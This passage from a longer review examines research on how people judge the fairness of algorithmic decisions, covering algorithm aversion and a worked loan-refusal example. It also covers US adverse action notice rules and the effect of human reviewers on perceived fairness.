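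Differences in study design may explain the rest. Esch and colleagues' participants had just typed in their preferences and experience, so a screen listing these as the relevant factors gave them no new information. They also saw this explanation before the result, which came in a message without reasons. Henning and Langenbach put the reason in the refusal letter itself, where a refusal without one may have seemed rude.

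Another difference is that Esch and colleagues' participants won some rounds and lost others, which gave them an obvious basis for their ratings. Henning and Langenbach's applicants all lost, so participants had little but the letter to base their ratings on. This could explain why outcomes dominated in Esch and colleagues' experiment, but not why the descriptions failed even among losers.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to run a single experiment that gives winners and losers either a description of the method or a reason for their own result. It would also help to make some of the decisions wrong. In both of these experiments, ratings changed with the wording or the outcome while the quality of the decision stayed the same, so neither could show whether people rate a sound decision higher than a faulty one.

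### Algorithm aversion

The gap between Meyer and the computer is an example of algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Their participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and had to choose whether to rely on a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

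Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. People revised their numerical estimates further towards advice if they believed it came from an algorithm.

Both experiments are early work in this field and studied users, who wanted a good forecast. Ms L does not necessarily want an accurate decision, because if the authority has few places, the most accurate allocation may leave her without one.

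*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent summary of how affected people react to algorithmic decisions in work and hiring. It combines 365 effect sizes from 73 samples, totalling 24,578 people. In most of the studies, one group read about a decision made by a person and another read about the same decision made by an algorithm. The effect sizes are correlations, and a negative correlation means that people reacted worse to the algorithm. Moritz's dissertation gives the figures in detail.

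| Reaction | Average correlation with use of an algorithm |
|---|---|
| All reactions together | −0.13 |
| Interactional justice (reasons and respect) | −0.21 |
| Trust | −0.20 |
| Procedural justice | −0.14 |
| Fairness | −0.13 |
| Attractiveness of the organisation | −0.16 |
| Wish to pursue the job | −0.12 |

These are small effects. With two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference of

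*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

standard deviations, so −0.13 means that ratings of the algorithm are about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Suppose one person judges a human decision and another judges an algorithm's. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first will give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no preference at all.

The effects also vary a lot around the average. Moritz estimates that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.19 within studies and 0.13 between them, or about 0.23 combined. If the true effects follow a bell curve around −0.13, nearly three in ten favour the algorithm. The generalization that people dislike being judged by algorithms is therefore a poor prediction for any particular case.

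The largest deficit is in interactional justice, which covers informational justice and respectful treatment. Moritz and colleagues propose that people expect the same things from software as from a person, including reasons, and react badly when they don't get them. That would explain why individual reasons helped the computer more than the official in Henning and Langenbach's letters, since the reasons make up for something people assume a computer lacks.

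Applicants and employees reacted negatively on average (−0.14 and −0.13), while the average for human resources professionals (−0.07) was not distinguishable from zero. The gap between the groups was not statistically significant, so this is not clear evidence that people affected by the decisions react worse than users. The difference was clearer between people who only received an algorithm's decision (−0.14) and people who worked with the algorithm (−0.04). People also reacted worse to full automation than to software that supports a human decision maker.

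Most of the studies used imagined scenarios, mainly in Germany and the United States, and justice results seemed to have been easier to publish when they were unfavourable to algorithms. Correcting for this moved the justice figure only from −0.17 to −0.15. A separate meta-analysis of consumer research by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a similar average difference of −0.21 standard deviations across 440 effect sizes. According to the project's website, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, the effects shrink as studies become more realistic. If the same holds for public services, an authority that automated its decisions would meet less hostility than Henning and Langenbach's 0.56 suggests, at least from people with no particular reason to distrust it.

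### Three proposed causes

Many people think a machine ignores what is individual about them. *Rejected by an AI?* reviews work by Lavanchy and colleagues (2023), who found that applicants worried software would miss their unique skills and rated its decisions as less fair even when it accepted them. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) described a related complaint, that algorithms reduce a person to what can be counted.

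The German letters support this explanation, since the gap narrowed when the computer cited the applicant's own facts. But this is an inference, because Henning and Langenbach did not ask participants whether they felt that the system had recognised the applicant as an individual. Applicants also have little reason to take comfort from such a letter, because a computer that cites the graduate's 8 credits has used one fact about her and may have had no way to consider a laboratory job that taught her the same material.

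A second explanation is that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. This was Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's original finding, and one reason may be that people think an algorithm can't learn from its errors. It explains well why someone abandons a forecasting tool after a bad week, but it can't easily explain the German results, because the participants never saw the computer make a mistake. At most, they expected computers to make mistakes in general. Refused applicants are in much the same position, because they usually see only one decision.

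The third explanation concerns the task. Lee (2018) found that people accepted algorithms for mechanical work such as scheduling, but thought them less fair than human managers for work that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring. Esch and colleagues asked each participant how mechanical or human every task was, and those who called a task more mechanical rated the system higher. The effect was consistent but small. A difference of one standard deviation in how mechanical a task seemed was associated with a rating 0.08 to 0.13 points higher, roughly a tenth of the effect of winning.

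People also disagree about which tasks count as human. The average ratings for all four of Esch and colleagues' situations were close to the middle of the scale, but participants differed widely. Moritz found no significant differences between screening, interviews and career development, although one might expect people to want a human far more for an interview than for sorting CVs. These are all personnel decisions, so they may be too alike to reveal an effect.

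The three causes need different remedies. If people fear that the system has ignored them, a letter about their own case should help, and there is some evidence that it does. If they worry that the system makes mistakes, a record of its errors would address that, though publishing it could easily make matters worse. If they think that only a human should decide, no letter will fully satisfy them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, a 2024 law article, adds another cause, the wish for agency and control. This fits the finding that people react better when they work with a system than when they only receive its decision.

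### When people rate the machine as fair, or fairer

Some studies find the opposite of the usual result. Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020) found that students thought university admissions by algorithm were less biased than those by a human committee, and fairer in both procedure and outcome. Henning and Langenbach's participants preferred the official in a university case until the letter gave an individual reason. The preference evidently varies even within one kind of decision.

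How people judge an automated decision may depend on the human alternative they have in mind. Miller and Keiser (2021) found that people may see automated decisions as fairer when their own social group has little representation among the human decision makers. Someone who expects prejudice from an official has good reason to prefer a computer, unless it was trained on that official's past decisions. In a study by Mirowska and Mesnet (2022), rejected job applicants considered an AI system's decision fair because they assumed, without checking, that it was objective and based only on relevant qualities. People can accept a biased system because they assume it is objective, just as they can accept Meyer's empty letter because they assume care.

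Explanations also don't always raise ratings of the machine more than ratings of the person. *Rejected by an AI?* predicted a smaller gain for the AI, because aversion would counteract the explanations, but found that they raised ratings whether a human recruiter or an AI system had rejected the applicant. Henning and Langenbach's larger gain for the computer may therefore be particular to public authorities, or to letters that stress the absence of a human.

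Only one of these experiments involved a real decision, and it was a minor one. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students in 39 courses at a German university who needed topics for presentations or projects. The students entered their preferences online. In some courses the lecturer claimed to allocate the topics personally, and in others the lecturer said an AI system would do it without the lecturer's input. Some students also heard that the process was fair.

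Neither difference affected the ratings. Overall fairness averaged between 3.66 and 3.79 out of 5 in all four groups, and the Bayes factor for the choice of decision maker was 0.19, which by the researchers' standard was evidence against an effect. Being told that the process was fair did nothing. How much students liked their topic was closely related to every rating. (They rated their own topics, so a student who thought the process fair may also have come to like her topic more.)

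A presentation topic matters less than a daycare place, and the researchers note that they could not test how students would react to a very bad result. The study does show how little a fairness rating can depend on how the decision was actually made. The same matching algorithm, which was not an AI system, allocated the topics in all 39 courses. In 19 of them, students were told that the lecturer had allocated the topics, and the lecturer paused for two or three minutes to make this believable before the students rated the decision's fairness.

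## A refused loan and the explanations that help

Nobody who rated these decisions could check whether they were right. In a worked example the reader can, so suppose a bank scores applications for home loans with the formula

points = 3 × *income* − 0.5 × *loan* + 2 × *years*.

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, the loan is in thousands of dollars, and *years* is how long the applicant has been in her current job. The bank lends to everyone who gets at least 50 points. One applicant earns $40,000, wants to borrow $160,000 and, according to her file, has been in her job for three years. She gets 120 − 80 + 6 = 46 points, so the bank refuses her.

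Lenders have long used scorecards that add up points like this. Many now use models far too complicated to write on one line, but the simple version is enough to show how an explanation can be true and still not help an applicant.

### Explaining the missing points

A feature explanation needs a comparison, because an income is only low relative to some other income. Suppose the bank compares her with the average applicant it has accepted, who earns $45,000, borrows $150,000 and has six years in the job. That person gets 72 points, 26 more than she does. Each factor's share of the gap is its weight times the difference:

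- income: 3 × (45 − 40) = 15 points
- loan: 0.5 × (160 − 150) = 5 points
- job: 2 × (6 − 3) = 6 points

Income makes up more than half of the gap, so the bank tells her that her income is too low.

To give a counterfactual explanation, the bank works out how she could have gained the four points she lacked. She could have borrowed $8,000 less (4 ÷ 0.5 = 8), for a loan of $152,000. She could have earned about $1,300 more (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33), for an income of about $41,300. Or she could have spent two more years in the job (4 ÷ 2 = 2), for a total of five. She could also have combined changes, such as borrowing $4,000 less and waiting one more year.

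The two kinds of explanation give very different impressions of how close she came to getting the loan. She earns $5,000 a year less than the average accepted applicant, but a raise of about $1,300 would have been enough.

### An error in the file

Suppose she has been in her job for six years, but someone at the bank typed a 3. With the correct figure she gets 52 points, so the bank should have lent her the money.

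"Your income is too low" doesn't help her find this out, because it would still be true if somebody corrected the file and she got her loan. It faithfully explains how she compares with the average accepted applicant, and after the correction her gap to that applicant would be 20 points, 15 of them from income.

Telling her to "borrow $8,000 less" hides the error even better, because the advice works. She applies again for $152,000, gets exactly 50 points and receives the loan. She is probably grateful to the bank, but she has $8,000 less than she was entitled to, and her file still shows three years.

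If the bank tells her instead that five years in the job would have been enough, she will call the bank, because she knows she has six. All three counterfactuals are true, but only this one exposes the mistake. A helpful bank is also most likely to leave this one out, because she can reduce the loan today but would have to wait two years to meet the employment requirement. When a bank selects the advice that is easiest to follow, it tends to drop facts about the applicant's past, which the bank can get wrong and the applicant can check from memory.

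| What the bank tells her | Does it help her get a loan next time? | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach the required score." | No | No |
| "Your income is too low." | A little | No |
| "Borrow $8,000 less." | Yes | No |
| "Five years in your job would have been enough." | Only if she waits | Yes |
| "Our file shows three years in your job." | Not by itself | Yes |

### Five rejection letters

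Langer and Valera, whose home loan experiment had 138 participants, compared letters much like the first three in this table. One letter gave no reason, and two named a factor, either income or bank balance. The other two gave advice, telling participants that they would have a higher chance of approval if they earned 10 per cent more or borrowed 10 per cent less. (In the worked example, these changes would bring the applicant to 58 and 54 points. Both would work, but both ask for more than she needs.)

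| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Letter without a reason | Gain from any explanation | Advice compared with a named factor | "Borrow less" compared with "earn more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to act on | 1.71 | +1.71 | +0.63 | +0.39 |
| Informational justice | 1.69 | +1.42 | +0.42 | +0.06 |
| Fairness of the decision | 2.08 | +1.05 | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Procedural justice | 2.42 | +0.71 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
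| Attractiveness of the bank | 2.04 | +0.87 | +0.38 | −0.20 |

Letters with any explanation scored better than letters with none on every measure, and letters that gave advice scored better than those that named a factor. But the letters with advice averaged about 3.3 for fairness, close to the midpoint of the scale. As with the German refusal letters, a good explanation mostly made people indifferent rather than displeased.

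Langer and Valera expected people to respond best to the advice to borrow less, because most would find it easier than getting a raise. Participants agreed that it was easier, but they rated it no higher for any kind of justice (the difference of 0.16 for fairness was not statistically significant), and they found the bank less attractive. Langer and Valera suggest that people had asked for a particular sum for a reason, so a bank that proposes a smaller one seems like a bad place to borrow. This seems right, since borrowing less means giving up part of what the applicant came for.

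The advantage of advice over a named factor is less certain than it appears in the table. Because of an error in the study materials, one letter named the bank balance instead of the size of the loan, so the two pairs of letters differ in subject as well as form. Langer and Valera also point out that advice gives people more information about how the system works, so participants may have valued that understanding rather than the guidance on what to do next.

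None of the five letters could have revealed an error in an applicant's data. Each listed the kinds of data the bank had received ("Your age, Tenure, Income, Bank Balance") but not the figures. If the bank had recorded only half of an applicant's income, her letter would have had the same wording as everyone else's.

Advice also leads people to expect success, and Langer and Valera warn that someone who follows it and still fails may react especially badly. The applicant who cuts her loan to $152,000 passes with no points to spare, so if the bank raises its threshold to 51 before she reapplies, she will be refused again despite asking for $8,000 less.

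### Is advice what people want most?

Langer and Valera based their letters on the idea that recourse is a primary need of people who have had bad news. In an early study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city, who thought aloud about invented cases of automated decisions, such as refused loans, expensive car insurance and frozen bank accounts.

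Several participants judged a refusal by whether it left the person something they could do about it. One approved of a bank that told a man how much more he would have had to earn, or how much less he would have had to borrow, to get the loan, and said "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another was given the share of women whose accounts a bank had frozen and complained that it was "no information you can do anything with". When a decision depended on things a person couldn't change, participants tended to call it undeserved.

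But they had other complaints that no advice would resolve. Some objected to any judgement based on what similar people had done, which one called "reducing a human being to a percentage". Others wanted a chance to negotiate, or thought the bank should know more about the applicant before it decided. One wondered whether a past customer who had failed to repay might have become terminally ill.

Binns and colleagues then tested four styles of explanation online:

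- how strongly each factor had counted for or against the person;
- a counterfactual explanation;
- a similar customer from the past and what happened to that customer;
- the share of people in the same groups who got a good result.

When 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refusal, they clearly preferred some to others, and the explanation that cited a similar customer did worst. The differences largely disappeared among 325 people who each saw only one style or no explanation.

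This matters for Langer and Valera's result because their participants could also compare letters, while an applicant with only one letter may not notice that a different bank would have phrased it as advice. Henning and Langenbach's participants also saw only one kind of reason, and they did not prefer counterfactuals to plain causes. The finding that any reason is better than none has stronger support, since Henning and Langenbach found the same with separate groups.

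In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) studied how much an applicant should be told. They randomly varied how much information people saw about an automated loan decision. People who got more information judged it more adequate, and in their comments they asked for recommendations they could act on. They also wanted explanations to be consistent with one another and with what they expected.

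That last wish can be dangerous. An applicant who expects banks to care about income will find "your income is too low" consistent with her expectations, and in the worked example that is why she would stop looking.

### An explanation, an appeal and a bank employee

Banks can do more for a refused applicant than explain. They can let her appeal, and they can have an employee watch over the system. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested all three measures together. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose bank had rejected an online application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. Each participant saw one version of the story, in which the researchers independently varied

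- whether the bank explained how much each factor had counted and what would have led to approval;
- whether an employee checked decisions about which the system was unsure;
- whether Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same decision maker, or could ask a new person to decide afresh.

The explanation raised ratings of informational justice, which Yurrita and colleagues call informational fairness. It accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in those ratings that the other measures did not explain. The right to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in them on the same basis. The kind of appeal Kim had made no clear difference. The explanation did not raise procedural fairness ratings overall, and it did not make participants value the appeal more, although in practice an applicant needs to know the reasons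 for a decision before she can argue against them.

The employee's oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, which is moderate evidence for no effect. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed a small one. In an exploratory analysis, participants thought the process slightly less consistent and slightly more biased when an employee took part.

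Yet when Yurrita and colleagues asked what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 wanted more human involvement, including some who had just read about an employee checking the system. They may have wanted someone Kim could talk to and not someone who worked out of sight. An employee who checks the worked example by looking at the file would find a 3 in it and no reason to doubt it. (How good such a person is at finding mistakes is a separate matter.)

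Part of the benefit of an appeal comes from how the researchers measured it. One of the seven items on their procedural fairness scale is whether the decision can be corrected. Participants who had read about an appeal naturally said yes, and this item showed by far the largest effect. Appeals also improved the rating for voice, but only from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65 on a scale from −3 to 3. Most people still thought that Kim had little say. Participants read only that an appeal existed, so their ratings can't depend on whether appeals at this bank ever succeed.

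Procedural fairness predicted how fair people found the whole process more strongly than informational fairness did, with coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27. This suggests that a bank that can afford only one improvement might gain more goodwill from offering appeals than from writing better letters. However, the figures come from the same people's answers to related questions and don't establish a cause.

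In the written comments, participants who saw no explanation asked for reasons more often than recourse. Of these 133 people, 115 wanted detailed reasons and 34 thought the bank should offer Kim another way forward. In a preliminary study with 58 people, 43 per cent preferred an explanation that combined the weight of each factor with a counterfactual, and 16 per cent preferred the counterfactual alone. People evidently value advice but want the reason with it. Asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 mentioned the factors and their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI itself. Wrong data was not a main theme, as one would expect with an invented applicant.

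### Changing the result oneself

An appeal leaves the decision to someone else, but in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) let people overrule the algorithm themselves. In the study, 71 people in 23 groups shared out snacks and drinks, which they kept. Each person privately gave points to the items they wanted, and a website called Spliddit divided the items using a mathematical rule for fair shares.

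Lee and colleagues then explained the rule and showed each group a table of everyone's points and what everyone had received. The rule alone did not persuade people that the result was fair, and the table had mixed effects. One participant had worried that another was getting the worst items, then saw from the table that the other person had wanted them. Others saw that they had received much less than the rest, measured in their own points, and became less satisfied. This drop counts in the explanation's favor, because satisfaction is useful evidence only if it falls when people find something to object to.

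Finally, the groups could try out other divisions, discuss them and change the result. Perceived fairness rose, although only 22 per cent of the groups changed anything. Seventeen people said they had looked for a better division and found none. Their satisfaction is worth more than that of someone reassured by a letter, because they had tested the result themselves.

The experiment had no comparison group, and every group went through the stages in the same order. The last stage also included a conversation, which many participants valued for its own sake, so control over the result may not account for all of the benefit.

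The table also made the algorithm harder to criticize, which should worry anyone who designs explanations. Twelve people blamed bad results on the participants' own choices of points rather than the algorithm. "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault," one said. Seven found it hard to complain because they seemed to have done well according to the numbers. One of them hadn't received what she wanted, but everyone could see that she had received her second choice.

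A bank could give applicants its formula as a calculator, though it can't let them approve their own loans. The woman in the worked example would enter $40,000, $160,000 and six years, see 52 points, and know at once that something was wrong, even if the bank had given her one of the two explanations that conceal the error. Banks have reason to hesitate, because people might try figures until they pass, then put those on the application. One of Binns and colleagues' participants raised the same worry. The bank would have to verify the figures, as it should anyway.

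### Refusal notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and amendments from 1976 require American lenders to explain why they refuse a loan. Regulation B, a set of rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), contains the details. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, lawmakers thought lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short so that they could improve or correct an error.

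CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, sets out what a notice must contain. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the loan, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The regulation, as quoted in a BankersOnline post, does not accept the common but empty explanations that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Deutsche Kreditbank's general information about scoring would hardly have met these requirements.

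The rule otherwise requires very little. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the CFPB says a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

If the lender used a report from a credit agency, a second law applies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the two laws serve different purposes. The second requires the lender to name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report, according to RegAlert.

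These duties were still in force in 2026. In 2022 the CFPB had stated in a circular that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in 2025 along with other guidance, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the law and the official interpretation stayed the same. A new rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and did not change the duty to give reasons. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which the website last checked a month later, still contained the sample refusal notices.

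The new rule reduces what an applicant can do with a reason. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* explains that the CFPB now holds that the Act does not cover practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others. Suppose that counting years in the same job excludes many more women than men. A lender must still tell a woman that her length of employment counted against her, but she can no longer challenge that factor merely because of its unequal effect.

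### Testing a notice on the worked example

Under the official interpretation, a lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants. It may use another method if the results are substantially similar. The average accepted applicant, with 72 points, is not one of the two official comparisons, so the bank in the worked example would have to choose again. The table adds invented averages for the two official groups and shows how many points the applicant falls short of each. A minus sign means she does better than the group.

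| Comparison group | Average income, loan and years | Income | Loan | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants | 45, 150, 6 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Applicants who just passed | 38, 150, 6 | −6 | 5 | 6 |
| All applicants | 43, 190, 4 | 9 | −15 | 2 |

Her income is the main reason for refusal in two rows and counts in her favor in the third. When she is compared with people who narrowly passed, her length of employment and her large loan count against her, so the notice would list "length of employment" first and "amount of loan" second.

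This is better than "income too low", because it identifies the entry that is wrong. But the notice need not include the figure in her file, so she may suppose the bank considers six years too short. She would then look for a smaller loan or give up, even though the lender had obeyed the law. A free copy of her credit report may not help either, since the 3 is in the bank's own file and the agency may have no record of her job.

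If the bank compares her with all applicants and gives only the main reason, the notice lists "income", which gives her no clue. The rule allows both comparisons, and a lender does not have to disclose which it used. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports the same kind of reversal in a realistic simulated model. An applicant had missed payments recently and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. With the same model and the same record, the main reason was missed payments when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but credit use when the comparison was with those whose payment histories were more similar.

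More complicated models add a further problem because factors can act together. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons. It uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change from a successful applicant's values to the refused applicant's. In an additive formula like the worked example, the order makes no difference. But suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 units of risk only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, so each of the joint factors gets 2. A notice that gives two reasons would then name late payments and credit checks. Correcting either joint factor alone would remove 4 units, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the lender has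 misrecorded the applicant's use of credit, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

Lenders could avoid much of this by printing the recorded values next to the reasons. Language models already write letters of this kind. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example, a loan refusal that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a set of German credit records. The letter told the applicant that he had asked for 48 months to repay, against an average of around 18 among approved applicants, and that his current account held between 0 and 200 marks. An applicant with 2,000 marks in that account would have known what to dispute. The researchers scored the letter as fully faithful because its figures matched the record and the model. A letter telling the woman in the worked example that she had been in her job for three years could earn the same score by matching her record, and she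 would see the error at once.

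## A human reviewer and what that person adds

If a refusal letter shows the applicant her recorded figures, she has to check them herself. A bank can also have an employee review the refusal, either before sending it or after she objects. The reviewer might make her feel that somebody took her case seriously, and might also catch a wrong figure in her file. Either benefit can occur without the other, and most experiments have measured only whether people feel better treated.

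### Decisions that people and AI share

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. The decision maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human, but the gap disappeared when a human had the final say.

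The researchers also compared thorough and brief reviews by the judge. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB of a seminar on the research, reports that even a brief review closed the gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In NJB, Black participants saw less of a gap between human and robot courts than white participants did. People who expect human judges to treat them unfairly presumably have less reason to find one reassuring.

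A smaller experiment on a legal decision supports the main result. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that the decision came from a human, an AI system or both. Participants rated the AI judge as significantly less fair, but rated the mixed decision much like the human one.

Merz, Shollo and Hopf (2026), in *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making*, found the opposite with 224 people and ethically sensitive decisions. Mixed decisions scored lower on procedural justice than decisions by a human alone or by AI alone. Explanations raised all three ratings somewhat, but mixed decisions still came last. Benevolence, meaning how much goodwill participants saw in the decision maker, explained most of the difference. Merz and colleagues suggest that people feel uncomfortable when it is unclear how a human and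 an AI share a decision, a discomfort they call "hybrid dysphoria".

The court experiments are the stronger evidence, because one of them is more than thirty times as large and the other found a result in the same direction. But courts may be a special case, because people know that a judge is responsible for the sentence even after consulting software. Responsibility may be much less clear when a manager and a program jointly choose whom to dismiss.

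In a fourth experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI decided by itself whether to send the owner a warning letter. In the other, it flagged suspicious properties, and an official judged each one and made the decision. Participants rated the process with the official about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The table compares these results with those from the same team's earlier loan study.

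| Study | What the person did | Compared with AI alone | Compared with a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yurrita's 2023 loan study | Checked cases where the system was unsure | No detectable difference | Not tested |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2025 | Judged each flagged case and decided | Fairer | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Reviewed a recommendation, with the final say | Fairer | No overall difference |
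| Demir and colleagues, 2026 | Shared a legal decision | Fairer | Similar |
| Merz and colleagues, 2026 | Shared an ethically sensitive decision | Less fair | Less fair |

### What people expect of a human

Before the holiday rental experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists and might one day be flagged by such a system. Most welcomed AI as a first filter but also wanted a person to check its results, partly because they expected bad data. "I know that databases can be outdated," one said. "There has to be someone checking." Eight of the 21 thought officials could correct the system's errors.

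One of them also wanted a polite person who was available to explain and help. Another thought owners should have a chance to argue, even though they might lie. Nearly all of them wanted to know which rule they had broken, but no reviewer can tell them that if the system has only calculated a probability.

In the experiment, the team measured three qualities of the decision maker: ability, benevolence and integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles). Adding the official raised all three scores, ability most. But benevolence stayed below the midpoint of the scale, which ran from −3 to 3, scoring −1.68 without the official and −0.49 with one. The researchers suspect that people feel at the mercy of a public authority because they can't choose a different one, or that they found the warning letter too harsh whoever sent it.

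Perceived ability and integrity predicted how fair people thought the process was. With the other qualities held constant, each extra point of ability went with 0.42 more points of fairness, and each extra point of integrity with 0.63. Benevolence did not significantly predict fairness after controlling for the other two, although it explained most of the result in Merz and colleagues' experiment.

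Yurrita and colleagues conclude that the official made the process seem fairer by making the decision maker seem more able and principled. This is plausible but hard to establish from their data. In separate analyses, ability and integrity each appeared to explain the whole effect, so the two ratings must overlap a great deal. The same people also gave all the ratings within a few minutes, so a general liking for the version with an official could have raised them all.

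Nobody told participants how many wrong flags the official had caught, so their ratings of ability were guesses.

### A hearing before a machine

If people want a human reviewer mainly so that a person will listen to them, a hearing before a machine should be a poor substitute. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this with 1,710 Americans. Each read about John Smith, who is refused a refund for a camera, denied bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or impossible to follow. At the algorithm's hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm assesses his credibility and emotions.

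The algorithm's procedure scored 0.47 points lower than the human's on a seven-point scale. A hearing added about 0.3 points, as did reasoning that John could follow. The gap between the algorithm and the human did not differ significantly across the three stories, although the researchers had thought people might accept an algorithm more readily for a smudged lens than for a prison sentence, which calls for moral judgement.

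They then repeated the bail story with 5,086 people to see whether a hearing raises fairness ratings more for a human judge than for an algorithm. The table gives the average ratings, calculated from their regression results.

| Decision maker | No hearing | Hearing | Reasoning hard to follow | Reasoning easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

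The hearing raised the judge's rating slightly more than the algorithm's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An algorithm that held a hearing still scored lower than a judge who held none. Together, a hearing and clear reasoning raised ratings by about as much as the gap between judge and algorithm, so an algorithm that offered both would seem roughly as fair as a judge who offered neither.

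John loses in every version, and participants saw no sign that his words had changed anything. They still credited the algorithm with listening, much as the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment valued commenting on a target that was already fixed.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also asked why people preferred the judge. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than beliefs about whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. The analysis was exploratory and can't prove a cause, because the researchers did not vary those beliefs. The result is still striking because the stories described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate. If people want human judges because they expect them to make fewer mistakes, it matters a great deal whether human judges actually make fewer mistakes.

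### Why people want a reviewer but care little about "oversight"

In the 2023 loan study, the employee's oversight had no detectable effect, yet many participants asked for more human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the person's role. The bank's system decided ordinary cases, while the city official decided every case. This explanation also fits the court experiments, where even the judge who did a brief review had the final say. People may care who has the authority to decide and pay little attention to how hard that person works.

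The two results also come from different kinds of questions. If researchers ask what would improve a process, people compare it with something better, most obviously a human. If researchers ask only for a rating, people may not compare the process with anything. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study by Nagtegaal in which, for complex tasks, people preferred a mixed decision only when they saw it next to the alternative.

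A third possibility is that people want human contact. The rental hosts wanted someone to talk to. In a 2025 study of review processes, people preferred reviewers who make a fresh decision and communicate with them directly.

People do not always welcome contact with an official, though. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research with marginalised people in the United States and India about public services. Some were afraid to contest a refusal, and others lacked the legal knowledge to do so. The researchers question the common assumption that human review is enough to make an automated process accountable.

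All three explanations are probably partly true, and they suggest an easy way to satisfy people. An organisation could give an employee the formal power to decide, have the employee phone applicants and listen kindly, and then let the employee approve whatever the system recommends.

### Can reviewers tell when the system is wrong?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. The policies let governments use a risky algorithm as long as a person can overrule it. That protects people only if the overseer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Green argues that the evidence suggests overseers cannot, since people follow wrong recommendations and overrule correct ones.

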